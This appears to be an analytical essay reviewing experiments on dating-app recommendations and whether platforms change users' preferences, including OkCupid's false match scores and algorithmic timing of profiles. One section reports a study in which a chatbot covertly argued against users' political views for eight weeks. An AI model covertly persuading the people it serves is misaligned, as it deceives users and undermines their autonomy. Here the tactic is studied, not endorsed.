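In an earlier study with 43 students, Tong and colleagues gave one group a single profile picked by the supposed algorithm and let the other group choose from four. The students with no choice felt less in control (3.37 compared with 4.45), but the groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or in wanting to meet the person. As Tong and colleagues acknowledge, the study changed both the number of profiles and the source of the recommendation, so it cannot separate their effects.

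Penn State's *Tailoring affects people's perceptions of dates suggested by online dating apps* describes an experiment in which Eugene Cho, S. Shyam Sundar and their team assigned 184 people to four groups that differed only in the questions they answered. One group answered questions about what they wanted in a partner, another about themselves, and a third about both. The control group gave only basic details such as gender and sexual orientation. Everyone then saw screenshots of a mock app with the same eight suggested partners.

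People who answered both sets of questions judged the largest share of the eight suggested partners worth dating. Answering only one set produced a smaller rise, and the abstract of *How do we like our online dates—customized or personalized?* (2022) reports a significant difference from the control group only for people who answered both. People with little interest or skill in new technology preferred untailored suggestions.

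Sundar concludes that the more information people provide, the more suggested partners they will find worth dating, and advises app planners to consider asking for as much as possible. But the suggestions hadn't improved. On this evidence, an operator could raise many users' opinion of their matches by lengthening the questionnaire and ignoring the answers. The most likely cause is again a belief about compatibility, although describing what one wants in a partner could also change what one looks for. Because the study used screenshots, nobody could reply, and the team measured only first impressions. OkCupid, by contrast, tested its match percentage on its own users, as it reported in *We experiment on human beings*.

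### Long runs and large menus

People on a real app judge one profile after another, and they become harder to please as they go. Pronk and Denissen (*A Rejection Mind-Set*, 2020) showed 315 single people aged 18 to 30 either 45 or 90 photographs of hypothetical partners, one at a time. The chance of acceptance fell by about 29% on average from the first photograph to the last, mostly within the first 13. The order was random, so the later candidates were no worse on average.

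In the second study, participants' choices could lead to real matches, which is rare in this literature. The 158 participants sent in their own photographs and judged one another, and when two people accepted each other, the researchers sent each the other's email address. Acceptance again fell by about 29%, but it stayed fairly level for the first 30 or so photographs before dropping faster. Women's chance of a match fell by 70% over the task, while men's did not fall significantly. Participants learned of their matches only afterwards, so the study can't show whether a recent match makes people choosier, though platform experiments can test this.

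Pronk and Denissen's third study suggests that the falling acceptance rate reflected changes in more than one term in the rule for saying yes, not only a higher *v* (greater selectivity). They divided 50 photographs into five blocks, and after each block asked 305 new participants how satisfied they were with the pictures and how many of the people pictured they thought would have accepted them in return. Both answers declined, and the declines statistically accounted for the growing rejection. The second question concerns the attainability belief, so some participants may have been rejecting people because they had lost hope of being accepted. However, the study did not manipulate either answer, and people who are tired of a task might give lower ratings to everything. Acceptance also fell significantly only for women.

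Pronk and Denissen also found that the number of people a participant had already rejected predicted the next rejection better than the number they had seen. They caution that the two counts are closely related and that separating them would take a new experiment. In all three studies, participants who rejected more people were somewhat less satisfied with the few they accepted.

None of this requires a change in taste, because someone can become choosier about all potential partners and still rank them in the same order. Pronk and Denissen did not test whether participants' rankings changed or whether their choosiness had faded by the next day.

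The order of profiles has a separate effect. In *Love at second sight*, Taubert, Van der Burg and Alais (2016) found that people doing a task modelled on dating apps were more likely to call a face attractive when the previous face had been attractive. An app could therefore improve a person's prospects by choosing who appears just before them. Here the menu affects a momentary impression, since only the preceding face differs.

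The number of options can affect how people later feel about their choice. According to Medical Xpress (2017), Toma and D'Angelo had 152 undergraduates choose a partner from either 6 or 24 online daters, and only some could change their minds. A week later, those with 24 options were less satisfied with their choice and more likely to switch. Those who had 24 options and could reverse their choice were the least satisfied. The experiment varied the size of the menu and, through reversibility, the value of continuing to look. A week is a long follow-up for these studies, but lower satisfaction with a choice isn't evidence that the students had come to want a different kind of partner.

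### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

An experiment on political persuasion gives some reason to doubt that a few minutes in a laboratory understate what a platform can do over months. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with a single openly persuasive conversation.

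Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The comparison slightly favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards. They had planned a follow-up four weeks later but did not run it, so how long either effect lasts is unknown.

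Part of the gap arose because the chatbot seldom had a chance to raise the topic, and four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered it. A dating app doesn't have this problem, since users come to it to look at profiles and it can repeat a face or a type every day. After adjusting for who received an argument, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068, still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose conversations offered more chances to raise the topic received more than twice as many arguments as those whose conversations offered the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

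The effect also seemed to depend on timing. It was 0.099 among people who had an opening within a day of the final survey and 0.059 among those who had one within a week. Velez and colleagues warn against reading these figures as causal, because users' own behaviour determined their group. The figures would still fit an influence that fades quickly, and Agudo and Matute took their ratings minutes after the last repeated photograph.

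The chatbot acted mainly on beliefs about a policy, through arguments, whereas repeated photographs contain no argument. So the political result doesn't show that months of exposure would leave romantic taste unchanged. But it does show that it's risky to multiply a small effect from one sitting by the number of days someone spends on an app. Users of the persuasive chatbot were also somewhat more likely to say it seemed biased and less willing to keep using it, even though the hidden arguments had barely changed their minds.

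## Platform experiments that changed what users were told

Several operators have run experiments that changed what users learned about candidates without changing the candidates. Because candidates on a live platform can ignore a message and users can lose interest after the first reply, these experiments can test whether a label or hint affects what happens between two people, which most laboratory studies can't.

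### False match scores on OkCupid

The dating site OkCupid gives each pair of users a match percentage based on their answers to a questionnaire. Users also say how they would like a partner to answer and how much each question matters, from 0 points for "irrelevant" to 250 for "mandatory". According to Malysz (2016), in *OKCupid*, the site calculates the share of each person's points that the other's answers earn, and the match percentage is the geometric mean of the two shares. If a man's answers earn 90% of a woman's points but hers earn 10% of his, their match percentage is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 30%. A high percentage therefore suggests that each would like the other. Like the compatibility badge in the laboratory, it can raise both *u*, the value of a match, and *p*, the chance of a yes.

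In July 2014 Christian Rudder, a founder of OkCupid, described a test of whether the site's match percentage worked only because users believed in it. OkCupid took pairs whose true score was 30% and told them it was 90%. The main outcome was how likely a first message was to lead to an exchange of four messages, the company's internal threshold for a real conversation.

When the site displayed the true 30%, users sent a first message 14.2% of the time, and about 10% of those messages led to a conversation. When it displayed the false 90%, Malysz reports, the rates were 16.9% and 17%. Multiplying the two rates shows that the overall chance of a conversation roughly doubled, from 1.4% to 2.9%.

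OkCupid also told some good matches that they were bad ones. The sociologist Lisa Wade explains that it took pairs with true scores of 30%, 60% and 90% and showed them one of those three scores at random, so the score shown was wrong two-thirds of the time. When pairs with a true score of 90% saw a score of 30%, a message had a 16% chance of leading to a conversation, according to Refinery29's *OkCupid Has Been Messing With Your Mind* (2014). A high true score that users couldn't see therefore helped about as much as a false high score, and pairs who had a high true score and saw it did best.

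The one-point gap between 17% and 16% is too little to support Refinery29's conclusion that a bad match who seems good is more likely to lead to a conversation than a good match who seems bad. OkCupid published no sample sizes or margins of error, and that gap would reach conventional statistical significance only with about 10,600 first messages in each group. The gap between 10% and 17% would need only about 180 in each group, which a popular site could easily collect. The false label probably did have an effect, but the data don't show whether it mattered more than true compatibility.

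Rudder went further and concluded that the suggestion made people actually like each other. Four messages are thin evidence for that, because people who trusted the score might reply and carry on a little longer without liking each other. A reader called Jennifer made this objection under the post. She had talked for two hours on dates with 90% matches who bored her, hoping such a high score would turn out to be right.

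OkCupid said the same pattern seemed to hold, in noisier data, for exchanges of contact information, which is a step closer to meeting. It reported nothing about dates or relationships. OkCupid told users their correct scores when the experiment ended, and could have checked whether their conversations continued after that. Continued conversations would have been much better evidence that the users had come to like each other.

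In another test, on 15 January 2013, OkCupid removed all photos from the site for seven hours, and users replied to first messages 44% more often than on a normal Tuesday. Many people stayed away that day, so the users who remained may have been unusually keen to talk. When the photos came back, 2,200 people were in the middle of conversations that had started without them, and according to Rudder those conversations "melted away". Whatever liking had developed was apparently too weak to last once users saw the photos, which hints that a correction can undo a preference formed without it.

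### The objection to lying about scores

Fortune (2014) objected that OkCupid had promised to match users with the most compatible people and had in effect lied to them. The Prindle Institute's *Social Media Experiments* raised the lack of consent, since users didn't know about the tests. One commenter on Rudder's post, who had run psychology experiments, thought it was fine to test a site by showing or hiding something, but called OkCupid's experiment "just lying to people" and recommended an independent review group. Another said she had turned down a lot of men because she trusted the match percentages.

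Rudder replied that every website experiments on its users. He argued that nobody really knows how to build a dating site, that most ideas are bad, and that companies find the good ones by experimenting.

This defence of experiments is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the scores had to be false. Rudder wanted to know whether the match percentage predicted anything by itself. OkCupid could have hidden the score from randomly chosen pairs and checked whether those with high true scores still had more conversations. Comparing them with pairs who saw their true scores would have shown the effect of displaying the score. This design would have missed only the effect of showing a false score, which an honest site has little need to know. The false scores may also have led some users to miss a good match, because a correction at the end of the experiment is little use to someone who has already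 moved on. Whether deceiving people wrongs them even when it does no harm falls under the autonomy standard.

### Seeing who has already said yes

In 2016 a large North American dating platform ran an experiment that gave some users true information. It randomly divided 100,000 new users into two groups. For a month, one group could see whether each candidate had already liked them, a feature users normally had to pay for. The other group could find out only by liking the candidate first.

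*So, Who Likes You?* (Bapna, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) found that women who had the feature sent 7.4% more messages. Matches, defined as exchanges of at least four messages, rose by 14.4% for women and 11.5% for men.

The feature also gave users information about their own appeal. Jui Ramaprasad, one of the researchers, explains in Maryland Smith Research's *Knowing “Who Likes You” Changes the Online Dating Game* (2022) that a like from a more attractive person can give an unconfident user the courage to view more profiles, while a like from someone unattractive can be discouraging. A single like can therefore change how attainable a user believes many other candidates are, and perhaps how selective the user is.

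In *Search Frictions and Sorting in Two-Sided Markets*, Yoo, Yao and colleagues (2025) used the same experiment to study homogamy (which economists call sorting), the tendency to pair with someone similar. They analysed 15,805 heterosexual users who viewed profiles one at a time on the mobile app. The table covers matches in which the user wrote first to someone who had already liked them. Desirability is a three-level score based on how many people had written to the user in the month before.

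| Difference between the two people | Couldn't see likes | Could see likes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age gap | 4.11 years | 4.53 years | 0.002 |
| Education gap | 1.72 years | 1.99 years | 0.039 |
| Different body type | 57% | 63% | 0.027 |
| Different race | 57% | 61% | 0.046 |
| Gap in desirability score | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.034 |

Users who could see likes matched with people who were less like them in age, education, body type and race, but closer to them in desirability. The differences are modest, and only the one for age would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for running five tests. But matches with people who hadn't liked the user showed no consistent change, as we should expect if seeing likes caused the differences. Users could learn little from a missing like, because the candidate might not have seen their profile yet.

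Yoo and colleagues then used the control group's data to estimate how likely each pair was to match, given both people's characteristics. When a candidate in the least likely third had liked the user, seeing the like raised the chance that the user would write to them from about 25% to 30% for men and from 4% to 6% for women. The increases were smaller, in percentage points, for the most likely third. The feature mainly encouraged people to write to candidates who would otherwise have seemed unlikely to be interested.

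Because the platform assigned the feature at random, the two groups had the same tastes on average. The icon that marked a like showed users that the candidate was interested, but added nothing about the candidate's looks, education or character. This raised *p* and removed some of the anxiety of approaching, which is part of the cost *c*. An operator with data only from the control group could easily have overestimated its users' taste for people of their own age and education, because some of what looked like taste was fear of rejection.

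Another possible explanation is that people become more appealing once we know they like us, in which case the icon would also have raised *u*. Yoo and colleagues assume that it did not, and note that the evidence about romantic attraction is mixed. Even if they are wrong, users would have been responding to a new fact about the candidate, which does not require a change in taste.

The effect on matches seems to have ended with the feature. The online appendix to *So, Who Likes You?* estimates that women with the feature received about 15% more matches during the month, and men about 14% more. In the following month the differences were 4% and 3%, and neither was significant. But these later estimates are imprecise. The range for women runs from a 6% fall to a 15% rise, so the data don't rule out a lasting effect. Some of the initial response was probably due to novelty, since the increase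 in likes sent to people who had already liked the user was no longer significant after the first week.

The number of matches is also a poor test for an induced preference shift. A month of talking to people of other ages and backgrounds could change someone's taste without changing how many matches they get. To detect this, the researchers would have to use the platform's records to compare the kinds of people the two groups approached in the third month, when neither could see likes.

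### How much homogamy comes from search frictions

Yoo and colleagues built a structural model to estimate how much homogamy results from search frictions, meaning the difficulty of finding and approaching a partner. A structural model is a set of equations for people's decisions that researchers fit to data and then use to simulate conditions nobody has observed.

In the model, a user first decides whether to like a candidate and then whether to send a message. Both decisions depend on the value of a match, the chance of getting one, the cost of acting and the value of continuing to look. Value and cost can't be separated using ordinary records. The experiment makes this possible because seeing a like removes the anxiety of liking that person back but is assumed not to change the value of the match.

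The researchers then used the estimated preferences to match the experiment's users by computer, using Gale and Shapley's deferred-acceptance algorithm. Each man proposes to the woman he ranks highest. Each woman provisionally keeps the best offer she has received and rejects the others, and the rejected men propose to their next choices until they run out of acceptable women. The resulting matching is stable, meaning that no man and woman would both prefer each other to the partners they have. Because the men propose, it is also "man-optimal", so each man gets the best partner he could have in any stable matching. The researchers ran one version with no costs and another in which costs limited whom users approached.

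In the man-optimal matches, the average age gap was 3.95 years with frictions and 4.61 years without them. Yoo and colleagues divide the first figure by the second and attribute the resulting 86% of homogamy in age to preferences and the other 14% to frictions. Using the same calculation, they attribute 24% of homogamy in schooling and 26% in race to frictions.

For desirability, their introduction mistakenly attributes 88% to frictions, whereas their detailed results attribute 88% to preferences and 12% to frictions. The effect of frictions also runs the other way. Removing them reduces the average gap in desirability from 1.03 to 0.90, so frictions were keeping equally desirable people apart.

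The other percentages also depend on which side proposes. When women propose instead, frictions account for only 3% of homogamy in age and 7% in schooling, and the schooling result is not significant. The result for race reverses, with couples more often of the same race when there are no frictions.

The calculation also has a problem, because the share of homogamy that frictions explain should be measured against random pairing, which has no homogamy. Given the racial make-up of the experiment's users, random couples would be of different races about 57% of the time. The simulated man-optimal couples were of different races 43% of the time with frictions and 58% without. Measured this way, frictions explain all of the racial homogamy in those matches, instead of 26%. Yet when women propose, couples with frictions are of different races 63% of the time, more often than by chance. The experiment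 gives decent evidence that frictions hide some of what people want, but I would not rely on any of these percentages for how much.

The simulation also suggests that removing frictions would spare users much of the effort and anxiety of finding a partner, though most would like their new partner only slightly better. With men proposing, men's partners moved up their rankings by only 2.4% of the full list, and women's by 0.8%. But the value of a match minus the effort and anxiety of finding it roughly doubled for both.

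### Popularity and explanations

Telling users that a candidate is popular can both raise the candidate's appeal and lower users' hope of a reply. Bojd and Yoganarasimhan (2021), in *Star-Cursed Lovers*, studied a mobile app where, in each game, four men and four women had 90 seconds to rank the members of the opposite sex. The app then used a stable matching algorithm to pair them, and matched users could write to each other. Each profile showed one to three stars, based on the rankings the person had received in earlier games.

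People with more stars generally received better rankings, but they were also better looking. To isolate the effect of the stars, Bojd and Yoganarasimhan compared the same person at different times. Of 24,653 users, 3,494 had a star rating that changed during the study. With three stars, the same people received worse rankings than they did with two, but they were more likely to receive first messages and replies after the game.

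Bojd and Yoganarasimhan conclude that users deliberately ranked popular people lower to avoid rejection. A change in popular people's perceived attractiveness would not by itself explain both results. During the game, a user who ranks a popular person first risks being matched with someone who never writes back. A user deciding whether to reply already knows that the other person is interested, so *p* is close to 1 and only the appeal of popularity remains. The penalty also came mainly from users who had had few successful conversations, which supports this conclusion.

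This evidence is weaker than that from a randomised experiment. Users could have changed their photos or descriptions when their stars changed, as Bojd and Yoganarasimhan acknowledge. Messages after the game also came only from matched partners, so people deterred by the third star were probably underrepresented among the senders. Still, an operator that treated these rankings as a record of taste would have underestimated how much users liked popular people.

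An app can also tell users why a candidate would want them. *Providing Explanations for Recommendations in Reciprocal Environments* (Kleinerman, Rosenfeld and Kraus, 2018) compared two kinds of explanation in experiments with 287 people on simulated and real dating sites. A one-sided explanation told the user what they would like about the candidate. A reciprocal explanation added what the candidate would like about the user, for example that the user is a doctor who enjoys hiking. Reciprocal explanations led to more acceptances when accepting demanded more of the user, such as writing a personal message. One-sided explanations worked better when accepting demanded almost nothing.

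The rule for saying yes predicts part of this pattern. If a like costs nothing and users can keep looking after a failed approach, they should like any candidate worth more to them than waiting, however small the chance of a reply, so information about *p* is irrelevant. As *c* rises, *p* starts to matter. The rule doesn't explain why the extra information did worse when a like was free, but the information may have distracted users from the candidate's own appeal.

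Users' ratings of transparency also don't prove that a system's explanations are accurate. In a preliminary test with 59 people, Kleinerman and colleagues used a recommender that relied on counts of the traits shared by people the user had written to. One group saw explanations that reflected this method. The other saw the traits that best distinguished the people they had written to from those they had viewed and passed over. The second group rated the system as more transparent (3.97 out of 5, compared with 3.41), although its explanations did not describe how the system had made its choices. Those explanations may have described the users' tastes better.

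### Warning school applicants about their chances

None of these dating studies directly measured users' beliefs about their chances. *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice* (Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues, 2022) did so for school choice. In Chile, families rank schools by preference and a central system assigns the places. The system gives families no reason to misstate their order, but they still have to decide when to stop looking for schools to add.

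Many stop too soon because they expect to get a place. In a survey of 48,929 applicants, those with some risk of going unplaced overestimated their chances by 32 percentage points on average. Applicants with almost no chance of a place thought their chance was nearly 70%. In dating, seeing a like made users more hopeful about particular people, whereas these families needed to become less hopeful.

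From 2017, the Chilean platform warned applicants whose predicted risk of getting no place was at least 30%. The researchers compared applicants just above this cutoff with those just below it, who were otherwise very similar. The warning led 21.6% of recipients to add schools, and those who did cut their risk by 58%. They also enrolled in schools that raised test scores by 0.10 standard deviations more. A similar policy in New Haven, Connecticut, led 13.8% of applicants near its cutoff to add schools and reduced their risk by 42%.

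Recipients also changed their beliefs about their risk, which supports the idea that the warning worked by correcting those beliefs. They were no less likely than before to enrol in the school that offered them a place, so there is no sign that the warning pushed them into schools they didn't want. In separate randomised trials, messages that encouraged families to add schools but gave no information about risk had no effect. When a platform forced applicants to add schools without explaining why, few enrolled where they got a place.

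## Platform experiments that changed who was shown and how many

Experiments that change who a dating app shows, or how many people it shows, are harder to run than experiments on labels, because the people being shown are also users. If an app shows Emi to one group of men more often, she has less time for the men in the comparison group, so the difference between the groups no longer measures the effect of the change alone. Researchers have dealt with this by comparing whole cities or regions, or by finding a software change that affected some users but barely affected the people around them.

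### A match makes the next like less likely

Pronk and Denissen's laboratory study did not settle whether a recent match makes people choosier. In *Improving Match Rates in Dating Markets Through Assortment Optimization*, Rios, Saban and Zheng (2022) tested this on an American dating app with about 800,000 active users, most of whom see three profiles a day. They found that each extra match makes a user less likely to like the next profiles, which they call the history effect.

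Ordinary records can't reliably measure the effect of matches on likes. Someone who has had a good date elsewhere may be pickier for a few weeks, and so give fewer likes and get fewer matches, which hides part of the effect. Experimenters also can't assign matches at random, because every match requires another user's like.

Each user of the app has a backlog of people who have already liked them and whom they haven't yet seen. Liking someone from the backlog creates a match at once. On 17 May 2019, the app stopped limiting backlog profiles to people who had logged in during the previous 45 days, and some users began to see people who had liked them long ago and had since stopped using the app.

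Rios and colleagues compared 6,412 users who saw at least one of these absent admirers with 8,398 similar users who had absent admirers but didn't see them. In the second group, the admirers had disabled their profiles, moved away, changed their preferences or stopped being single, all for reasons unrelated to the user. The first group got about 0.23 more matches per person. The researchers then measured liking at the next login, within about three days, too soon for users to notice that a match had gone silent.

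The paper reports that an extra match reduced the probability of a like by 3.2% to 6.3%, while Gilbert (2022), in *Cupid's Code*, gives 8% to 15%. These are probably the same result, because users liked roughly 40% of the profiles they saw, and a fall of 3.2 to 6.3 percentage points from 40% would be a relative fall of about 8% to 16%.

The comparison isn't quite a randomised experiment. The absent admirers were often more attractive than the people they replaced, and seeing an attractive profile one day could make the next day's candidates look worse, even without a match. Rios and colleagues adjusted for the attractiveness of the profiles each user had seen, which should remove most of this problem.

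### Selectivity, attention or taste

In INFORMS's *Swipe Left or Swipe Right?*, Saban says that users "become pickier" when they have many matches. In the rule for saying yes, this corresponds to a higher *v*, the value of waiting. The paper also suggests that users may have less time for new conversations, which would make another match harder to pursue.

The extra matches were with people who had left the app and could seldom reply, so few can have led to conversations that took up anyone's time. If those matches still reduced liking, the prospect of a conversation must have been enough to reduce it. This favours the selectivity explanation, although some users may have been keeping time free for a reply that never came.

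A match also raises the attainability belief, *p*, which is a user's belief about their chances, and this should make them more willing to approach other people. The measured effect is net of any such encouragement, so matches may increase choosiness more than estimated.

There is little reason to think that taste changed. An earlier draft by Rios and colleagues reports that, in ordinary records, older matches had a smaller effect on liking, which looks more like a passing state than a new taste. But the statistical model couldn't have detected a change in taste, because it assumes that a recent match lowers the appeal of every candidate equally and so leaves their ranking unchanged. To find an induced preference shift, the researchers would have to compare which candidates the two groups liked, as well as how many.

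### Choosing the moment

Rios and colleagues built the history effect into an algorithm that picks each user's daily profiles. It starts from the predicted chance that each person will log in and like each candidate. It then searches for the set of lists, across all users, that should produce the most matches today and tomorrow. In this search, each expected match carries a penalty because it will make the user choosier. The algorithm turns the solution into actual lists and repeats the calculation the next day with the new likes and matches.

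In August 2020 the app used this algorithm in Houston for a week and kept its old one in Austin and Dallas–Fort Worth. The table compares that week with the week before.

| City | Likes before | Likes after | Matches before | Matches after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston (new algorithm) | 11,083 | 10,091 | 704 | 890 |
| Austin | 11,440 | 11,243 | 901 | 836 |
| Dallas–Fort Worth | 15,067 | 14,796 | 1,113 | 1,168 |

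After adjusting for changes in the other two cities, Rios and colleagues estimate that Houston gained about 27 matches a day, or 27%. This estimate comes from only one treated city, but Houston's improvement was more than double the next largest among the app's markets with at least 400 matches a week, and a second trial in Austin also succeeded. The company's own rules still determined most of the lists, and the algorithm freely chose only 38% of the profiles.

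Likes in Houston fell by 9% while matches rose by 26%. The old algorithm favoured people whom users would like, and the new one gave more weight to whether those people would like them back. An operator that judged its recommendations by likes would have concluded that they had got worse.

The timing of profiles probably contributed only a small part of the gain. In simulations, about 80% of the improvement came from better predictions of who would like whom, and about 20% from the history effect. Rios and Torrico (2023), in *The Dating Heuristic*, simulated a refined version of the algorithm under several other assumptions, including that users stop liking anyone once they have more than five recent matches, or that they gradually lose interest in the app. The refined version beat the app's own algorithm in every case, so we can't infer from the success of the Houston trial why people like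 fewer profiles after getting matches.

Saban told Gilbert that it may be better to save a really good option for when the user is having less success. The policy in the published simulations is slightly different. As a user's recent matches increase, the algorithm tends to hold back people who have already liked that user, unless there are many of them. It fills the list with more attractive profiles so that the user keeps liking people at a steady rate.

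Showing a profile at the right time can get a like from a user who would have rejected it a week earlier. Nora, the invented user, accepted a climber only once she expected less from waiting. Users of this app see each profile at most once, so their response in the week the app chooses is final.

Whether this serves Nora depends on why she has become less choosy. If she really has fewer prospects, she has good reason to lower her standard and accept the person the app has shown her. If she is only dispirited after a bad week, she may say yes to someone she will soon lose interest in. Rios and colleagues counted matches but didn't report what happened afterward, so their results don't distinguish these cases.

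A company that profits from keeping people on the app could also use the same estimates to hold back likely matches until a user is about to leave. The Houston algorithm instead maximised matches. It also accounted separately for the effect of recent matches on liking, which is good practice for any recommender. Without that term, a model could misclassify a week of pickiness as a change in taste, which would then affect the next profiles shown.

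### A cap on expected matches in Japan

Sekiya and colleagues devised a method to reduce crowding on CoupLink. It ranks all possible pairs by δ, the predicted chance that they will match, and works down the ranking. It recommends the woman to the man if he has room on his list and she has room under her cap of 1.5 expected matches a day. Each recommendation counts δ toward her cap.

Suppose Emi has a δ of 0.032 with every man, as she did with the man in the earlier example. Forty-six recommendations use up 1.472 of her cap of 1.5. The method then shows her to a forty-seventh man with probability 0.875, which brings her exactly to the cap, and the remaining men see someone else. Aya, whose δ is 0.005, could appear on 300 lists before reaching the same cap. A cap on the number of lists would treat the two women alike, although Emi gets over six times as many matches from each appearance.

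In a simulation using CoupLink's own predictions, the cap reduced total matches by 21% but raised effective matches, which the paper calls "effective dates", by 7%.

The live test ran from 13 to 26 January 2026. CoupLink used the cap in Kanto, the region around Tokyo, and kept its existing system in Kansai and Tokai. Compared with people in those two regions, people in Kanto each received about 0.26 more likes per day. Matches and effective dates did not clearly change. The people who received likes sent slightly fewer messages, though the drop was only marginally significant.

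Effective dates rose significantly only when the researchers excluded the top 0.1% of receiver-days, the days on which particular people attracted the most attention. Before the test, this group received 4.6% of all recommendations in Kanto, but their matches led to an exchange of messages only about a third as often as other people's. Sekiya and colleagues conclude that the cap removed attention that was unlikely to lead to a conversation and helped the other 99.9%.

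This is plausible, but the exclusion removes the people who lost attention because of the cap, so a gain among everyone else is not surprising. With only two areas to compare, the usual significance tests are also unreliable, as the researchers acknowledge. An effective date is weak evidence of how a relationship develops. The live measure counts the people who got at least one match that day, so it shows how widely matches were spread.

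Likes may have risen because the cap changed whom men were shown. Once Emi reaches her cap, Aya can take her place on a man's list. He is twice as likely to like Aya as Emi, but Aya is much less likely to like him back. Likes then go up and predicted matches go down, as they did in Kanto, and the men look keener in the data even though they haven't changed. The cap also gives more exposure to people the old system seldom showed, which matters for fairness.

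### How many people a user may choose

A platform can also change choice capacity, which HKUST (2022) describes as the number of potential partners a user can view and select. Jung, Lim and colleagues randomly varied it for men and women on a dating platform, which Fox School of Business' *The Secret To Making Matches in Two-Sided Markets* identifies as a South Korean app. Giving men more capacity produced the most choices, but giving women more capacity was the most effective way to increase matches.

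The likely reason is that a match needs a like from each side and women's likes were scarcer, so each extra one produced more matches. An operator that wanted activity would therefore raise the limit for men, and one that wanted matches would raise it for women. In both cases, people may send more likes without any change in what they want. When likes are limited, using one on a doubtful candidate means having one fewer for somebody better. A higher limit makes that loss smaller, so *v* falls and candidates who were just below the line become worth a like.

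*The secret to Finding Love*, by Jung's team, also reports something close to the history effect. According to its abstract, users made significantly fewer choices after another user had chosen them. This result comes from a structural model of users' behaviour, so it is less secure than the randomised comparison, but it suggests that merely being chosen can make people more selective.

### Recommendations in hiring and job search

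Employers and job seekers also have to choose each other, and experiments in labour markets have followed them further, to hiring. *The Effects of Algorithmic Labor Market Recommendations* (Horton, 2017) reports an experiment that recommended workers to employers with vacancies in an online labour market. Employers with technical vacancies were 20% more likely to fill them if they received recommendations. The workers they recruited this way were much like those employers recruited on their own, and there was no sign that they displaced other applicants. The recommendations therefore seem to have made suitable workers easier to find without changing what employers looked for.

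Recommendations can widen a job seeker's search. In the 2019 study *Providing Advice to Jobseekers at Low Cost*, Michèle Belot, Philipp Kircher and Paul Muller invited unemployed people to search for real jobs on a special website once a week for 12 weeks. For half of them, the site used labour-market data to suggest other occupations that might suit them. The people who saw these suggestions considered a broader range of jobs and got more interviews, especially if they had previously searched narrowly.

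This is the closest parallel to a dating app that persuades someone to consider a different kind of partner, and it doesn't require a change in taste either. Suggesting an occupation shows the job seeker new vacancies and implies that people with their background can get them, which raises *p*. Someone who applies may have always wanted that kind of work but assumed they couldn't get it.

In a much larger trial on Sweden's biggest online job board, Thomas Le Barbanchon, Lena Hensvik and Roland Rathelot found that personalised recommendations raised employment by 0.6% over six months. The effect was modest, and it doesn't show whether job seekers came to want different jobs.

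### When the recommender changes and the user may not have

Most of these experiments lasted a few days or weeks, but a longer one would not necessarily settle whether people themselves had changed. An experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms shows why an effect can outlast its cause without such a change.

In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign to get a platform's users to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late. For a week in spring 2022, the platform gave these videos a small boost in the rankings between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The boost stopped once a user had received one of the videos. About 18% of the treated users received one, compared with 2% of the others.

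The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the week and total use by 2.18%. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned from users' responses to the boosted videos. Before the campaign, it rarely showed celebrity content to some people who would have enjoyed it, so it had little data to correct that error. The boosted videos provided the data, and later updates changed the feed. In the following eight weeks, treated users' feeds contained relatively more games and anime and relatively fewer videos about books and cars. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity entertainment before the experiment generally gained more.

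Users also became more likely to watch what the system recommended, and this increase was spread across nearly all categories. If the campaign had given them a new taste for celebrities, the increase should have been concentrated in related categories. Luo and colleagues attribute it to the system choosing better videos within each category. Viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't control, did not change, so it is less likely that users had become fonder of the platform in general.

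The researchers inferred from the recommender's output that it had learned, and they accept that they can't fully rule out a change in users. Some details also fit their account poorly. Celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, compared with 3.9% for games, which is odd if the system had mainly discovered an interest in celebrities. And the effect on late-night use is surprisingly large for a single boosted video.

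Even so, the platform assigned the boost at random, and the two groups' feeds differed for weeks afterwards. Whatever the cause, differences in behavior between users watching different feeds don't show that they want different things. Similarly, if a dating app promoted one kind of person for a week and a user liked a few of them, the recommender could easily keep showing that user the same kind of person for months, even if the user's taste had never changed.

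The test proposed earlier for the experiment that let users see who had liked them was to compare the kinds of people the two groups approached in the third month. By then, the recommender would have trained on two different sets of likes and might be showing the groups different candidates, which could make their choices differ even if their tastes had not changed. To detect a change in taste, the platform would have to show both groups the same profiles, or at least choose profiles with a model it froze before the experiment.

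## Records of messages, partners and marriages

Most experiments on dating platforms track users only as far as a like or a short conversation. Records of messages and marriages cover far more people, and the marriage records include an outcome many users care deeply about. But nobody assigned these people to a platform at random, so any pattern could reflect who joined as well as how the platform affected them.

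### A reply across racial lines

In *The Limits of Racial Prejudice* (2013), the sociologist Kevin Lewis analysed the messages of 126,134 American OkCupid users over two and a half months. Kiderra reports in *Race and Romance, Online* that Lewis knew who sent each message, who received it and when, but not what it said. He studied only the first message between two people and the first reply. He also limited the study to heterosexual contacts between users who chose exactly one of OkCupid's five largest racial categories: Black, White, East Asian, Hispanic or Latino, and South Asian.

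Users of every race wrote disproportionately to people of their own race. This tendency was strongest among East and South Asian users and weakest among white users. Users were more willing to reply to someone of another race than to write first, though race still affected replies. Popular Science's *How Racist Is Online Dating?* quotes Lewis's finding that women of all races replied disproportionately to white men.

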